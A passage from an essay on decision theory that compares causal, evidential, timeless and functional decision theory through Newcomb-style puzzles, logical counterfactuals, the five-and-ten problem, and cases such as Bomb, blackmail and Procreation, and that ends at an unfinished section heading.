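In other problems, the revising never stops. Gibbard and Harper described a traveller who must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted her destination and is waiting there. If she is more than 50% confident that she will go to Aleppo, then by CDT she should go to Damascus, but as soon as she expects to go to Damascus, she should go to Aleppo. Gallow accepts that this is a problem for CDT, but he thinks there is something right about the advice, because whichever city she settles on, she should expect that going to the other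 would have saved her. A follower of TDT calculates that Death would be waiting in either city and has no reason to prefer one, so she can at least stop deliberating.

Gallow discusses another losing bet, which tests how CDT handles information about the future. A fair coin is about to land, and a $50 bet pays $150 on heads. A reliable oracle says it will land tails. Some versions of CDT use the coin's objective chance to work out what would happen if the agent bet. The bet's expected value is then 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so these versions recommend it even though the agent knows she will lose.

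A partial repair is to say that if she does bet, the result of betting is whatever actually happens. If *b* is her probability of betting, the bet is then worth −50*b* + 25(1 − *b*), or 25 − 75*b* dollars. This is positive when *b* is below a third and negative when it is above, so she goes back and forth again. Gallow's solution is to hold fixed everything that her choice doesn't cause, including which way the coin lands. The bet then loses $50, so she refuses it.

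A causal decision theorist who uses what she knows about herself and holds the right facts fixed therefore doesn't waste money on either bet. She still gets only $1,000 from Newcomb's boxes, but that was the original complaint against her theory, and the side bet adds little to it.

### Four meanings of "influence"

Much of the argument about whether a player can influence the forecast comes from using one word for several relations.

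| Does her choice... | CDT | EDT | TDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the forecast? | No | No | No |
| cause it? | No | No | No |
| determine it, as the output of her computation? | Can agree, but sees no reason to one-box | Doesn't need to say | Yes, and this is the reason to one-box |
| give evidence about it? | Yes, but this is no reason to one-box | Yes, and this is the reason to one-box | Yes, but evidence alone isn't enough |

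To *change* something is to make it one way at one time and another way later. An egg that is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m. has changed. Nobody thinks that one-boxing makes an empty box fill up. Yudkowsky points out that in this sense nobody changes the future either, since there is only one future. Somebody who works harder and now expects to get tenure has changed her prediction rather than the future. Gallow, who defends CDT, also assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past.

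The objection that the boxes are already filled has to rest on the lack of a causal link between the player's choice and what is in the boxes. It isn't enough that the contents are fixed, because if determinism is true, tomorrow's breakfast is fixed too, and people can still influence what they eat. The objection would be just as strong if the Predictor filled the box an hour after the choice, without checking what the player had done.

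Only a few philosophers think that some choices *cause* earlier events. Gallow reports that one of them, Roberts, argues that putting the sticker on a present would cause Santa to have put the toy inside. But followers of TDT don't need backward causation, and the standard story rules it out.

Yudkowsky wants decision theorists to stop talking about changing outcomes and to say that a decision determines them, even if they were settled beforehand. He illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem by the writer Martin Gardner, in which the second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a very large number on it. The player gets a million dollars if the number is prime, but she can't tell by looking. The Predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take that box alone. Gardner thought it obvious that nobody can make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees,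 and adds that nobody can change the output of her own decision computation, which is just as fixed as the number's primality, even though we still say that the decision is up to her.

The example shows that "this isn't up to me" doesn't follow from "this is fixed", but it doesn't establish that the number on the slip is up to her. A causal decision theorist can say that her decision is hers because it comes from her own beliefs and aims, whereas someone else wrote the number. A follower of TDT will answer that the Predictor picked the number by working through those same beliefs and aims. They disagree about whether the output of a person's reasoning is still her doing when it appears outside her own head.

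*Evidence* is the weakest of the four relations. Yudkowsky borrows a case from Matt Weiner in which a friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it and have rockets in their heels that fire during a rescue. All robots decide to jump in after the victim, and almost no humans do. Deciding to jump would be excellent evidence of having rockets, but no decision can give a person rockets.

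Under UDT, a choice can also determine something without giving the player evidence about it. With transparent boxes, for example, her choice counts as having determined the contents even though she could already see them.

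## Saying which computation is yours and what would follow from another output

A player can determine a forecast through the output of her computation only if two questions have answers. The first is which physical processes run that computation, and the second is what would have happened if it had returned something else. The standard puzzles stipulate both answers. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) rely on the idea that every implementation of the same mathematical function gives the same result, even in counterfactual cases. But there is no agreed method for identifying an implementation or working out the counterfactual.

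### When two machines run the same computation

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates the result, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs our algorithm in another notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical machines, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we read their displays. The same would apply to a player and a simulation of her, so whether FDT recommends one box or two would depend on an arbitrary choice of notation.

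A commenter replied that notation doesn't matter if we can translate it. If the simulation announces "une boîte" or "deux boîtes", the player can still see that "one box" corresponds to "une boîte", and that this pair of outputs is better for her than the other. The bets on the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune support his point. If the machine on Neptune were the foreign model, somebody who knew how both machines worked but hadn't done the multiplication could still see 669,186 on one display and infer that the other will show −669,186. She can bet on this without deciding whether the two algorithms are "the same".

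MacAskill raises a harder version of the objection. On most accounts, a process runs a computation if we can map its physical states onto the steps of the computation, and there are usually many such maps. Under one of these maps, some part of the US economy might match the player's reasoning. In that case, if her reasoning had returned something else, the economy would have been different too, which would change the value of her options for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

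The bets also help here. To map the economy onto the player's reasoning, you would normally have to know each step of her reasoning, so no one could learn her next choice by watching the economy, but they could by watching a simulation of her. A follower of TDT could therefore count a process only if a well-informed onlooker could learn the player's choice from it before working that choice out. This rules out the economy, but it makes logical dependence relative to an onlooker, because someone who calculates faster has less left to learn. It also doesn't give the dependence a direction. Another commenter noted that "if I chose this, my simulation would too" and "if my simulation chose this, I would too" both seem true, whereas causation runs only one way. The onlooker can learn about either choice from the other, so the onlooker's bets don't show which one the player sets and which one follows.

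Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the longest replies under MacAskill's post. He agrees that the many possible maps are one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and that a good account would leave the economy alone. He points out that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so they could treat logical dependence the same way, though he concedes that more indeterminacy is worse than less. He also thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. This last argument will persuade people who think suffering is a matter of computation, but MacAskill doesn't have to accept that view.

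### Predictors that know very little

Most predictors wouldn't run or represent the player's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the Predictor bases its prediction on nationality. Under FDT, the link between the prediction and the player's choice would be a mere statistical correlation, so the player should two-box. MacAskill finds this odd, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor made its prediction.

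Nationality is a poor example, though, because an English player knows she is English, as a commenter pointed out. If the Predictor never fills the box for the English, her taking one box is no evidence that the box holds a million, so EDT may well recommend two-boxing too. MacAskill's objection needs a trait that the player can't observe in herself, perhaps a pattern in a brain scan that has nothing to do with her reasoning. EDT would then recommend one-boxing and FDT wouldn't, which would disappoint many people who were drawn to FDT because it one-boxes.

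Demski has some sympathy with the complaint and says FDT seems to two-box more often than he would like. But he isn't sure that a player should one-box against every weak predictor, and he suggests that even a forecast based on nationality could depend on her a little. Suppose she is one of the 10% of Scots who two-box partly because of a fairy tale they read as children. If her reasoning had led her to one-box despite the fairy tale, the others' reasoning might have led them to one-box too.

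Whether this matters depends on the Predictor's rule. Suppose it fills the box for every Scot if more than half of Scots one-box. A shift of ten percentage points then changes the outcome only if the present share of one-boxers is between 40% and 50%. If the player thinks there is a 2% chance of that, and is sure that the others would shift with her, her expected gain from one-boxing is 0.02 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $19,000. These figures are invented, but a forecast could depend slightly on someone's reasoning in this way, even if the Predictor doesn't model her in particular.

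### The jump in advice

MacAskill next objects that FDT treats reading a trait and making a prediction very differently, although no sharp line separates them. He starts with a physical process, like the lesion that makes people smoke, that both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then supposes that somebody examines the process and puts in the money if she sees that it will make the player one-box. MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one-boxing, and asks why adding a person should matter so much. He also imagines a long series of cases in which the process itself gradually becomes more like a Predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

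The MIRI editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* answered the first case by denying that FDT switches. In the simplest diagram, the process still comes before the player's decision and doesn't depend on it, no matter who examines the process afterwards. This seems right, and it matches the verdict on the gum case.

The same commenter compares the choice in the gradual series to choosing between two hotels. If the price of the cheaper one gradually rises, you eventually switch to the other, and nobody considers this a flaw in how you choose. Demski adds that CDT's advice can also flip after a slight adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent is in.

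But at the point where you switch hotels, the two are worth the same to you, so you lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong one near that point. A player who is unsure whether the forecast tracks her also loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly near her threshold. MacAskill's series is more troubling if logical dependence is all or nothing. Adding one neuron to the process could then raise the gain from one-boxing by $1 million, from −$1,000 to $999,000, even for a player who knew every physical detail. To avoid this jump, TDT needs logical dependence to come in degrees.

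Yudkowsky's arrow from a computation to a probabilistic prediction of it carries a probability for each forecast given each output, and these probabilities can change smoothly from one case to the next. He called the arrow ad hoc, however, because causal networks and proofs work differently. In a causal chain from A to B to C to D, someone who knows only A can remain unsure about D, and learning C would tell her more. If A *implies* B, which implies C, which implies D, then anyone who knows A and can follow the proof is already certain of D. Yudkowsky wrote that if his arrow ever led an agent to imagine a world she could tell was inconsistent, someone would have to replace it with a better way of handling the uncertainty.

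### Supposing something impossible

If the player's computation returns "one box", then the conditional "if it had returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would have been empty" begins with a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers call such conditionals *counterpossibles*. Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should never imagine an inconsistency she can already see. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. Someone who knows the proof and supposes the theorem false can quickly derive a contradiction. Similarly, a player who hasn't finished deciding can imagine her computation returning either answer, but not two answers at once.

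This rules out some scenarios, but it doesn't specify what happens in the rest. MacAskill tries to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value. FDT's diagram avoids this by changing only the nodes that arrows lead to from the output. But then somebody has to justify leaving out the other arrows, since arithmetic seems to be connected to everything.

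Schwarz also has three specific worries. The first is that FDT's suppositions might work like those in proofs by contradiction, where a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime and accepts whatever follows, including absurdities. If so, had FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have held a million dollars and a round square.

His second worry is that the player's probabilities are incoherent when she supposes a different output. While supposing this, she has to remain certain of elementary arithmetic, or she couldn't calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails what her function really returns, and a classical probability function assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from propositions with probability 1. Schwarz presses the point because Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem of Joyce's that assumes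 coherent probabilities and derives expected utility from simpler constraints on preference.

The last worry is about what else changes when we suppose that a function has a different output. We know roughly how to suppose that an event at a particular time and place had gone differently, but a function has no date or location. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that FDT returned A in the first, it is unclear whether she can still assume that it returns B′ in the second. If she can't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in a problem she isn't facing.

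Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition. The player could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes here, which is possible because such agents exist. This seems promising when the Predictor has studied what kind of agent she is, because a different kind of agent would have led to a different forecast. It seems less useful for two players who have never met and happen to reason alike. Ordinary counterfactual reasoning gives no reason to think that if one had been a different kind of agent, the other would have been different too. FDT's impossible supposition was meant to provide that connection.

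Demski answers the worry about coherence with *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything they entail. He considers it substantial progress, but so far it has only given him a conditional more like EDT's, which is the probability of getting the million *given* that the program turns out to return "one box". He still sees a grave difficulty in defining what would follow if the program returned something else.

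### The five-and-ten problem

Schwarz's first worry can also apply to an actual program. Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and gets whichever it takes. It has its own source code and a description of the situation, but no diagram, so it has to prove for itself what each choice leads to. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, includes problems of this type.

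A simple version of such a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof of a statement of the form "if the program takes $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes $10, it gets *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems the program could never find such a proof.

The trouble comes from how logicians use "if". In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is:

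| Statement | If the program takes $10 | If the program takes $5 |
|---|---|---|
| "If it takes $5, it gets $5" | True | True |
| "If it takes $10, it gets $10" | True | True |
| "If it takes $10, it gets $0" | False | True |

Let S be the statement "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes like this.

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
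2. The program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It therefore gets $5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program's proof system can follow steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this conditional.
6. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□S → S) → □S.
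7. So S does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The program has made no logical mistake. It takes the $5, so in the logician's sense it is true that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a short explanation on LessWrong, calls a low valuation of an act a spurious counterfactual when an agent can prove it only because the proof is self-fulfilling. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* stresses that this goes beyond the rule that anything follows from a falsehood, because the program acts on the proof and so makes its conclusion true.

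Step 6 needs some care when the search has a limit, because the usual form of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for programs with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show how such programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by the same kind of reasoning as above, such a proof exists and they cooperate. A repair that banned all self-fulfilling proofs would also prevent this cooperation.

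The versions of TDT and FDT that use a diagram avoid the five-and-ten problem only because somebody has already written down what follows from each output. The problem appears when a program has to work this out for itself, as FDT would have to if nobody supplied the diagram.

### Attempts to repair the program

One proposal is to let the program act on the first proof it finds that either option is better. In a case this simple, it would probably find the genuine proof that $10 beats $5 before the spurious one that relies on Löb's theorem. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* includes this proposal but warns that nothing guarantees this order, and that a spurious proof is more likely to come first as the world becomes more complicated.

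The *chicken rule* is more thorough. Before comparing anything, the program looks for a proof that it won't take one of the notes, and if it finds one, it takes that note. The program can prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so a proof of S would quickly give it a proof that it doesn't take the $10. It would then take the $10, which would make S false. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of S, provided that the program searches slightly longer proofs for this check than for the comparison. The rule depends on the system being consistent. A program with a faulty proof system might prove that it will never do something disastrous, and the rule would then make it do that.

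Programs that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar weakness. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is about agents that use logical induction, which works like a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. A trader can bet that some act would turn out badly if the agent chose it. If the bet leads the agent to avoid the act, the trader loses no money and can bet the same way next time. The post discusses making the agent take every possible act with some small probability, so that it has data on each act from times when simpler versions of the agent tried it at random.

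This works for the two notes, but in Newcomb's problem it matters whether the Predictor can foresee the random choices. A player might normally two-box but one-box at random in one game out of a hundred. If the Predictor foresees only her normal choice, the box is empty whenever she experiments, so she gets nothing in those games, compared with $1,000 in the others, and learns to keep two-boxing. If it also foresees the experiments, she gets a million dollars from each and learns to one-box. When the Predictor can't foresee the random choice, that choice is much like a stranger pressing the button for her, and a follower of TDT wouldn't accept it as a test of her own decision.

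*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that an agent ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance. One reply was that this solves the problem of the two notes but is basically CDT, because the agent evaluates each act by a causal intervention. It might therefore fail on other problems that people wanted proof-based versions of UDT to solve, such as the absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed the other. A causal intervention on his choice at one exit leaves his choice at the other unchanged, although the same reasoning produces both. A proof-based program has an advantage here because what it proves about its output applies at both exits.

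### Formal accounts and what they assume

In his replies to MacAskill, Demski offers two simplified models as evidence that a theory of logical counterfactuals would have something to describe. One is *modal UDT*, which uses a branch of logic that treats "provable" much as other logics treat "necessary". Roughly, an output counts as possible if there is no proof that the agent won't return it. A deterministic agent therefore has a well-defined set of alternatives to compare, even though it will return only one of them. The model applies only when the agent and its surroundings can be stated in that logic.

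Models of this general kind also fail in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has more computing power than the Predictor and can work out its forecast. Once the agent has proved what is in the opaque box, it has no reason to leave the $1,000. The Predictor can still tell in general terms that such an agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A less powerful agent might have got the million. Yudkowsky's rule seems to have the same problem, since an agent that can work out more will see more inconsistencies and so be allowed to imagine fewer scenarios.

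Demski's other model is a game tree for a single player. The tree shows every point at which she might have to act, every chance event, and the payoff at the end of each path, and she chooses the policy that does best over the whole tree. She never has to suppose anything impossible, because the tree already specifies what happens under each policy. Demski says the model doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. Somebody also has to mark which points in the tree must receive the same choice, such as the player's own decision and her simulation's, so the model assumes an answer to MacAskill's question about identity.

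MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" because it depends on an account of counterfactuals that nobody has given. Demski repeats Yudkowsky's reply that CDT has the same gap, and he doubts that causal structure would be easier to learn. If a robot repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, it would see the simulation match its every move, and it might conclude that it controlled the simulation long before it learned that the two were running on separate computers. It is plausible that a robot would reason this way, but a causal decision theorist would say that its conclusion was wrong.

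Demski had also argued that CDT cannot avoid counterpossibles either, because physics is mathematics, so a different physical event would be a different mathematical fact. A commenter objected that you can take a physical system, change its state at one moment, and run the same equations forward. This breaks a physical law at that moment, but what follows is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Schwarz likewise denies that Lewis's, Joyce's or Skyrms's version of CDT ever requires an agent to suppose something impossible. CDT has an advantage here, since philosophers have several detailed models for supposing that someone had acted differently but no agreed one for supposing that a function had a different value.

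*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, argues both that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are very implausible. These objections are consistent only if the second is about how people informally apply the theory. In some cases the informal reading is clear enough to criticise or defend. For example, any account that a follower of FDT could accept would imply that Andy's copy, if it runs without faults, returns whatever Andy returns. The vagueness matters most when a predictor relies on rough estimates, resemblances or unconscious traits. An adviser who isn't sure whether such a forecast tracks the player can lower the probability that it does, but some of this doubt is about what "tracks" means, and learning more about the Predictor won't remove that part.

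## Testing the procedures by how they fare

Proponents of TDT and its relatives like to compare decision theories by their results, because people who disagree about which computation a player runs can still agree about how much money she takes home. They put followers of each theory into the same problems and see who ends up with the most. Causal decision theorists doubt that this measures rationality. Even someone who accepts the comparison has to decide which problems to include, and whether to start counting payoffs before the forecast or at the moment of choice.

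### What makes a problem fair

Some problems are useless for testing a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible way to choose, but its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who used it. To exclude problems that favour a theory in this way, Yudkowsky sorts problems by what their payoffs depend on.

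| Payoffs depend on | Example | Who does best |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the agent has already performed ("action-determined") | A Predictor that fills the box after watching her choose | Followers of CDT, though others can match them |
| Choices she makes or will make ("decision-determined") | Newcomb's problem | Anyone who one-boxes, for whatever reason |
| How she reaches her choices | A predictor that rewards alphabetical choosers | Whoever the predictor favours |

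He counts the first two kinds as fair. In Newcomb's problem, the rules refer only to the player's choice, once when the Predictor fills the box and again when she takes her boxes. The problem is still fair if the Predictor makes mistakes, such as filling the box for one-boxers with only 90% probability, because it treats all one-boxers alike.

The rules have to be fair, and past results can make unfair rules look fair. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people ill for a month if they have one genotype and for a day if they have the other. If everyone who has tried B so far had the first genotype, the payoffs will seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine. But people with the second genotype who know all this would be foolish to choose A.

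Yudkowsky then invents an agent called Gloria, who knows the rules of any decision-determined problem. She calculates the average payoff to agents who make each choice, and makes the choice with the highest average. With a 90% Predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so she takes one box. He designed TDT to agree with Gloria on these problems. Nobody can outperform her on them, but that follows from how he defined her, and he says that CDT suits action-determined problems in the same way. The test is therefore biased towards TDT unless there is an independent reason to use the wider class of problems.

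He has two such reasons. First, the wider class contains the narrower one, and Gloria does as well as anybody in the narrower class, so she loses nothing by being ready for both. Second, people respond to what they expect others to do. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue the hitchhiker and wants $100 from him afterwards. She doesn't need to admire honesty, dislike any theory or be a good judge of character to leave behind a man who won't pay. If being the sort of man who pays raises his chance of rescue by one in ten thousand, and rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, that increase is worth the full $100.

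CDT can handle some of this through reputation, because keeping a promise causes people to trust you later. But this only works if you will deal with them again. Suppose a follower of CDT will play Newcomb's problem five times. She might one-box early on to influence later forecasts, but she will two-box in the last round. A Predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty in that round whatever she did before, so she has no reason to one-box in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

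### Who decides what is fair?

Schwarz objects that a fair problem is supposed to be one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the theories disagree about what "depends" means. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do best. If dependence has to be causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. He accepts that on some reading followers of FDT may do better in many fair problems over the long run, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill adds that each side already believes its own choice has the higher expected utility in the classic cases, so counting those cases as evidence for FDT begs the question.

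The definition has also become broader. In 2010, Yudkowsky allowed the rules to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Read strictly, this excludes the transparent boxes, because a player who would take both on seeing them full may never see them full. It also excludes the case of a hitchhiker who is left in the desert and never has to decide whether to pay. The later version, which Schwarz quotes, includes "counterfactual behavior", what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. The cases in which an agent loses most by following its policy are fair only under this later definition.

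Yudkowsky claims only that a follower of CDT who expects to face decision-determined problems will wish she were Gloria, unless she values following CDT for its own sake. He leaves it to the reader to decide whether that makes CDT irrational.

### A Predictor that hates TDT

No decision theory can do best in every situation. Suppose that at 7 a.m. a Predictor inspects how each player makes decisions. It leaves the opaque box empty if she follows TDT and puts a million dollars in it if she doesn't. Her choice of boxes doesn't affect whether the money is there.

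| | Opaque box | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of TDT | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Follower of CDT | Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Follower of EDT | Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The follower of TDT takes both boxes because no output of her computation would have filled the opaque one. She makes the same choice as the others, for a good reason, but gets a million dollars less. If the Predictor hated CDT instead, followers of CDT would lose the million. Yudkowsky contrasts this case with Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT would get the million if she were going to take one box.

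The case also shows that followers of TDT don't always fare best. One who hears about this Predictor at 6 a.m. would do well to adopt some other theory before the inspection, just as a follower of CDT would do well to become a one-boxer before an ordinary forecast. MacAskill makes a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say it would be good news to hear that your daughter follows FDT. He says this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want her to follow any other theory. And if you knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, you would hope she followed CDT.

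### Measuring by the prior

Demski suggests a more exact measure, the expected utility of a policy under the prior probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill thinks this gives silly results. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. Under his prior, the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility, yet he should obviously choose hummus.

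Demski answers that the measure applies to policies, and a policy can respond to tasting. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance that he will prefer avocado, and eating the sandwich he prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7, while choosing whichever he turns out to like is worth 1. So even judged by the prior, the best policy is to eat hummus if he finds that he likes it. This resolves the sandwich case, but using the prior has a drawback when somebody has predicted what the agent would do after learning something.

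### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to make that loss as large as possible. A woman faces two open boxes and has to take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. It errs once in every trillion trillion forecasts. It also left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box and so had put a bomb in the left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her again.

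FDT tells her to take the left box. If dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker, the costs are:

| | Expected cost before the forecast | Cost once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $0.000000000000000001 | $1,000,000 |
| Take the right box | $100 | $100 |

This holds unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. If eight billion people each played once a second, the predictor would make a mistake about once every four million years. A policy of taking the left box therefore carries almost no risk before the forecast, but following it kills her once she is looking at the bomb.

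CDT and EDT both recommend the right box. So does a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. He thinks any plausible theory must respect it. A Bayesian might object that nobody should be certain of anything, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

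Demski defends the recommendation. He thinks a problem should include a description of how people get into it, so that we can judge policies by how they do overall. In this case, someone whose policy is to take the left box has almost no chance of seeing a bomb. He compares a person who complains on seeing one to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now says the bet was irrational.

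But the comparison omits that the gambler has already lost, while the woman hasn't lost anything yet and can still walk away for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees the losing result and can then decide whether to pay. If this gambler pays because it was a good bet, she is following the policy when it can only hurt her. Defenders of FDT accept this, and some add that no theory can take the right-hand box here and do as well as FDT everywhere else. That is true if "doing well" is judged by the prior probabilities, but MacAskill rejects that measure.

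One commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so a bomb can be there only if the predictor made one of its rare mistakes. The woman's response to the bomb is then unconnected to the prediction, and UDT recommends the right box too. If the simulation also saw a bomb, she might wonder whether she is the simulation. If her policy is to take the left box, the simulation sees a bomb every time, while the real woman sees one only once in 10²⁴ games. But MacAskill can stipulate that she knows she is the real one.

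The argument continues. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 post that defends one-boxing, notes that much criticism of FDT concerns recommendations like this one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, from July 2026, removes the simulation loophole by specifying that the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb.

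An adviser with a real client in this position could recommend the right box without giving up FDT. The note might come from a fraud who puts a bomb in the left box whatever anyone would choose. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 if the predictor is genuine and costs $999,900 if it isn't, so it is the better policy only if a fraud is less than about one ten-thousandth as likely as a genuine predictor. It's hard to see how anyone could be that confident the predictor is genuine. The case is still a good objection to FDT, because MacAskill can stipulate that the client is that confident.

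### Paying a blackmailer $1

The stakes are more ordinary in Schwarz's blackmail case, where a single payment of $1 to a very reliable but fallible blackmailer would save the victim from ruin. Schwarz doesn't say how bad ruin is or how often the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose that ruin would cost the victim $100,000, that the blackmailer approaches only people he expects to pay, and that he is wrong equally often about payers and refusers.

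| Blackmailer's error rate | Expected cost of a policy of refusing | Expected cost of a policy of paying | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $0.99 | Paying |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | About $1 | Paying |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | About $1 | Refusing |

After the demand arrives, refusing costs $100,000 and paying costs $1 in every row.

In 2022, a commenter who defends FDT objected that Schwarz had got it wrong, because FDT tells people to pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. The table supports this objection. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a follower of FDT pays any demand up to about $1,010. Schwarz replied that for some highly reliable blackmailers, FDT still recommends accepting ruin to save a dollar, which the last row of the table also supports.

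A commenter pointed Schwarz to another defender, who says that a person reading the demand shouldn't assume she is the real victim. She might be a hypothetical one whom the blackmailer is imagining while he decides whether to make the threat, and her choice determines which she is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defender's point seems clearer without the imaginary victim. If the victim's reasoning had led her to refuse, the demand would probably not have come. Schwarz understands this, but doesn't think it matters to someone who has already received the demand.

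He prefers to compare theories without asking how people came to face a problem. This comparison generally favours selfish followers of CDT, and he admits he can't prove that it is the better test.

### Procreation

FDT can also lead its followers to do badly because of what somebody else decided. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

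Schwarz gives no figures here either, so suppose that a life without a child is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with one is worth 20, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that his father's choice had a 90% chance of following the same computation as his own, and that if it didn't, the man would exist whatever he chose.

| | Value before the father chose | Value now that he exists |
|---|---|---|
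| Have a child | 20 | 20 |
| Don't | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 100 |

FDT therefore recommends having the child, as it does whenever the probability of a shared computation is above 80%. A follower of CDT with the same father doesn't have a child, and has a life five times as good.

Defenders have replied that the story is impossible. The father would have had the same reason to procreate only if his existence had depended on his own father's choice, and so on back through the generations. The first man in the line must have lacked that reason and so would have remained childless. But what a person computes depends on what he believes, and the first man might have wrongly believed that his father faced the same choice. In any case, Schwarz says only that the man in the story has reason to believe his father faced the same choice.

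A better reply, which another commenter made in 2022, is that the case gives the two theories different problems. The father follows FDT whatever his son follows, so the son's reasoning is linked to his own existence only if the son also follows FDT. To make the problem fair, we could suppose that everyone's father decided as they do. Followers of CDT would then rarely be born, and a policy of having children would be worth 20, while a policy of not having them would be worth almost nothing. The few followers of CDT who existed by accident would still be happier than everyone else.

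The same reply applies to a case from the comments. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks him to give back $9. She had read about FDT and worked out that it recommends returning the money, which amused her. If it had recommended refusing, she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and gives back the $9, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps the $20. The commenter calls this fair because Alice never asks which theory Fred follows. But her payment depends on how a follower of FDT would reason, not on how a follower of CDT would, so the two versions of Fred aren't in the same position. This defence of FDT works, but it means that the promised advantage doesn't cover dealings with people who respond to what FDT recommends instead of to what the person they are dealing with will do.

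### Three autopilots

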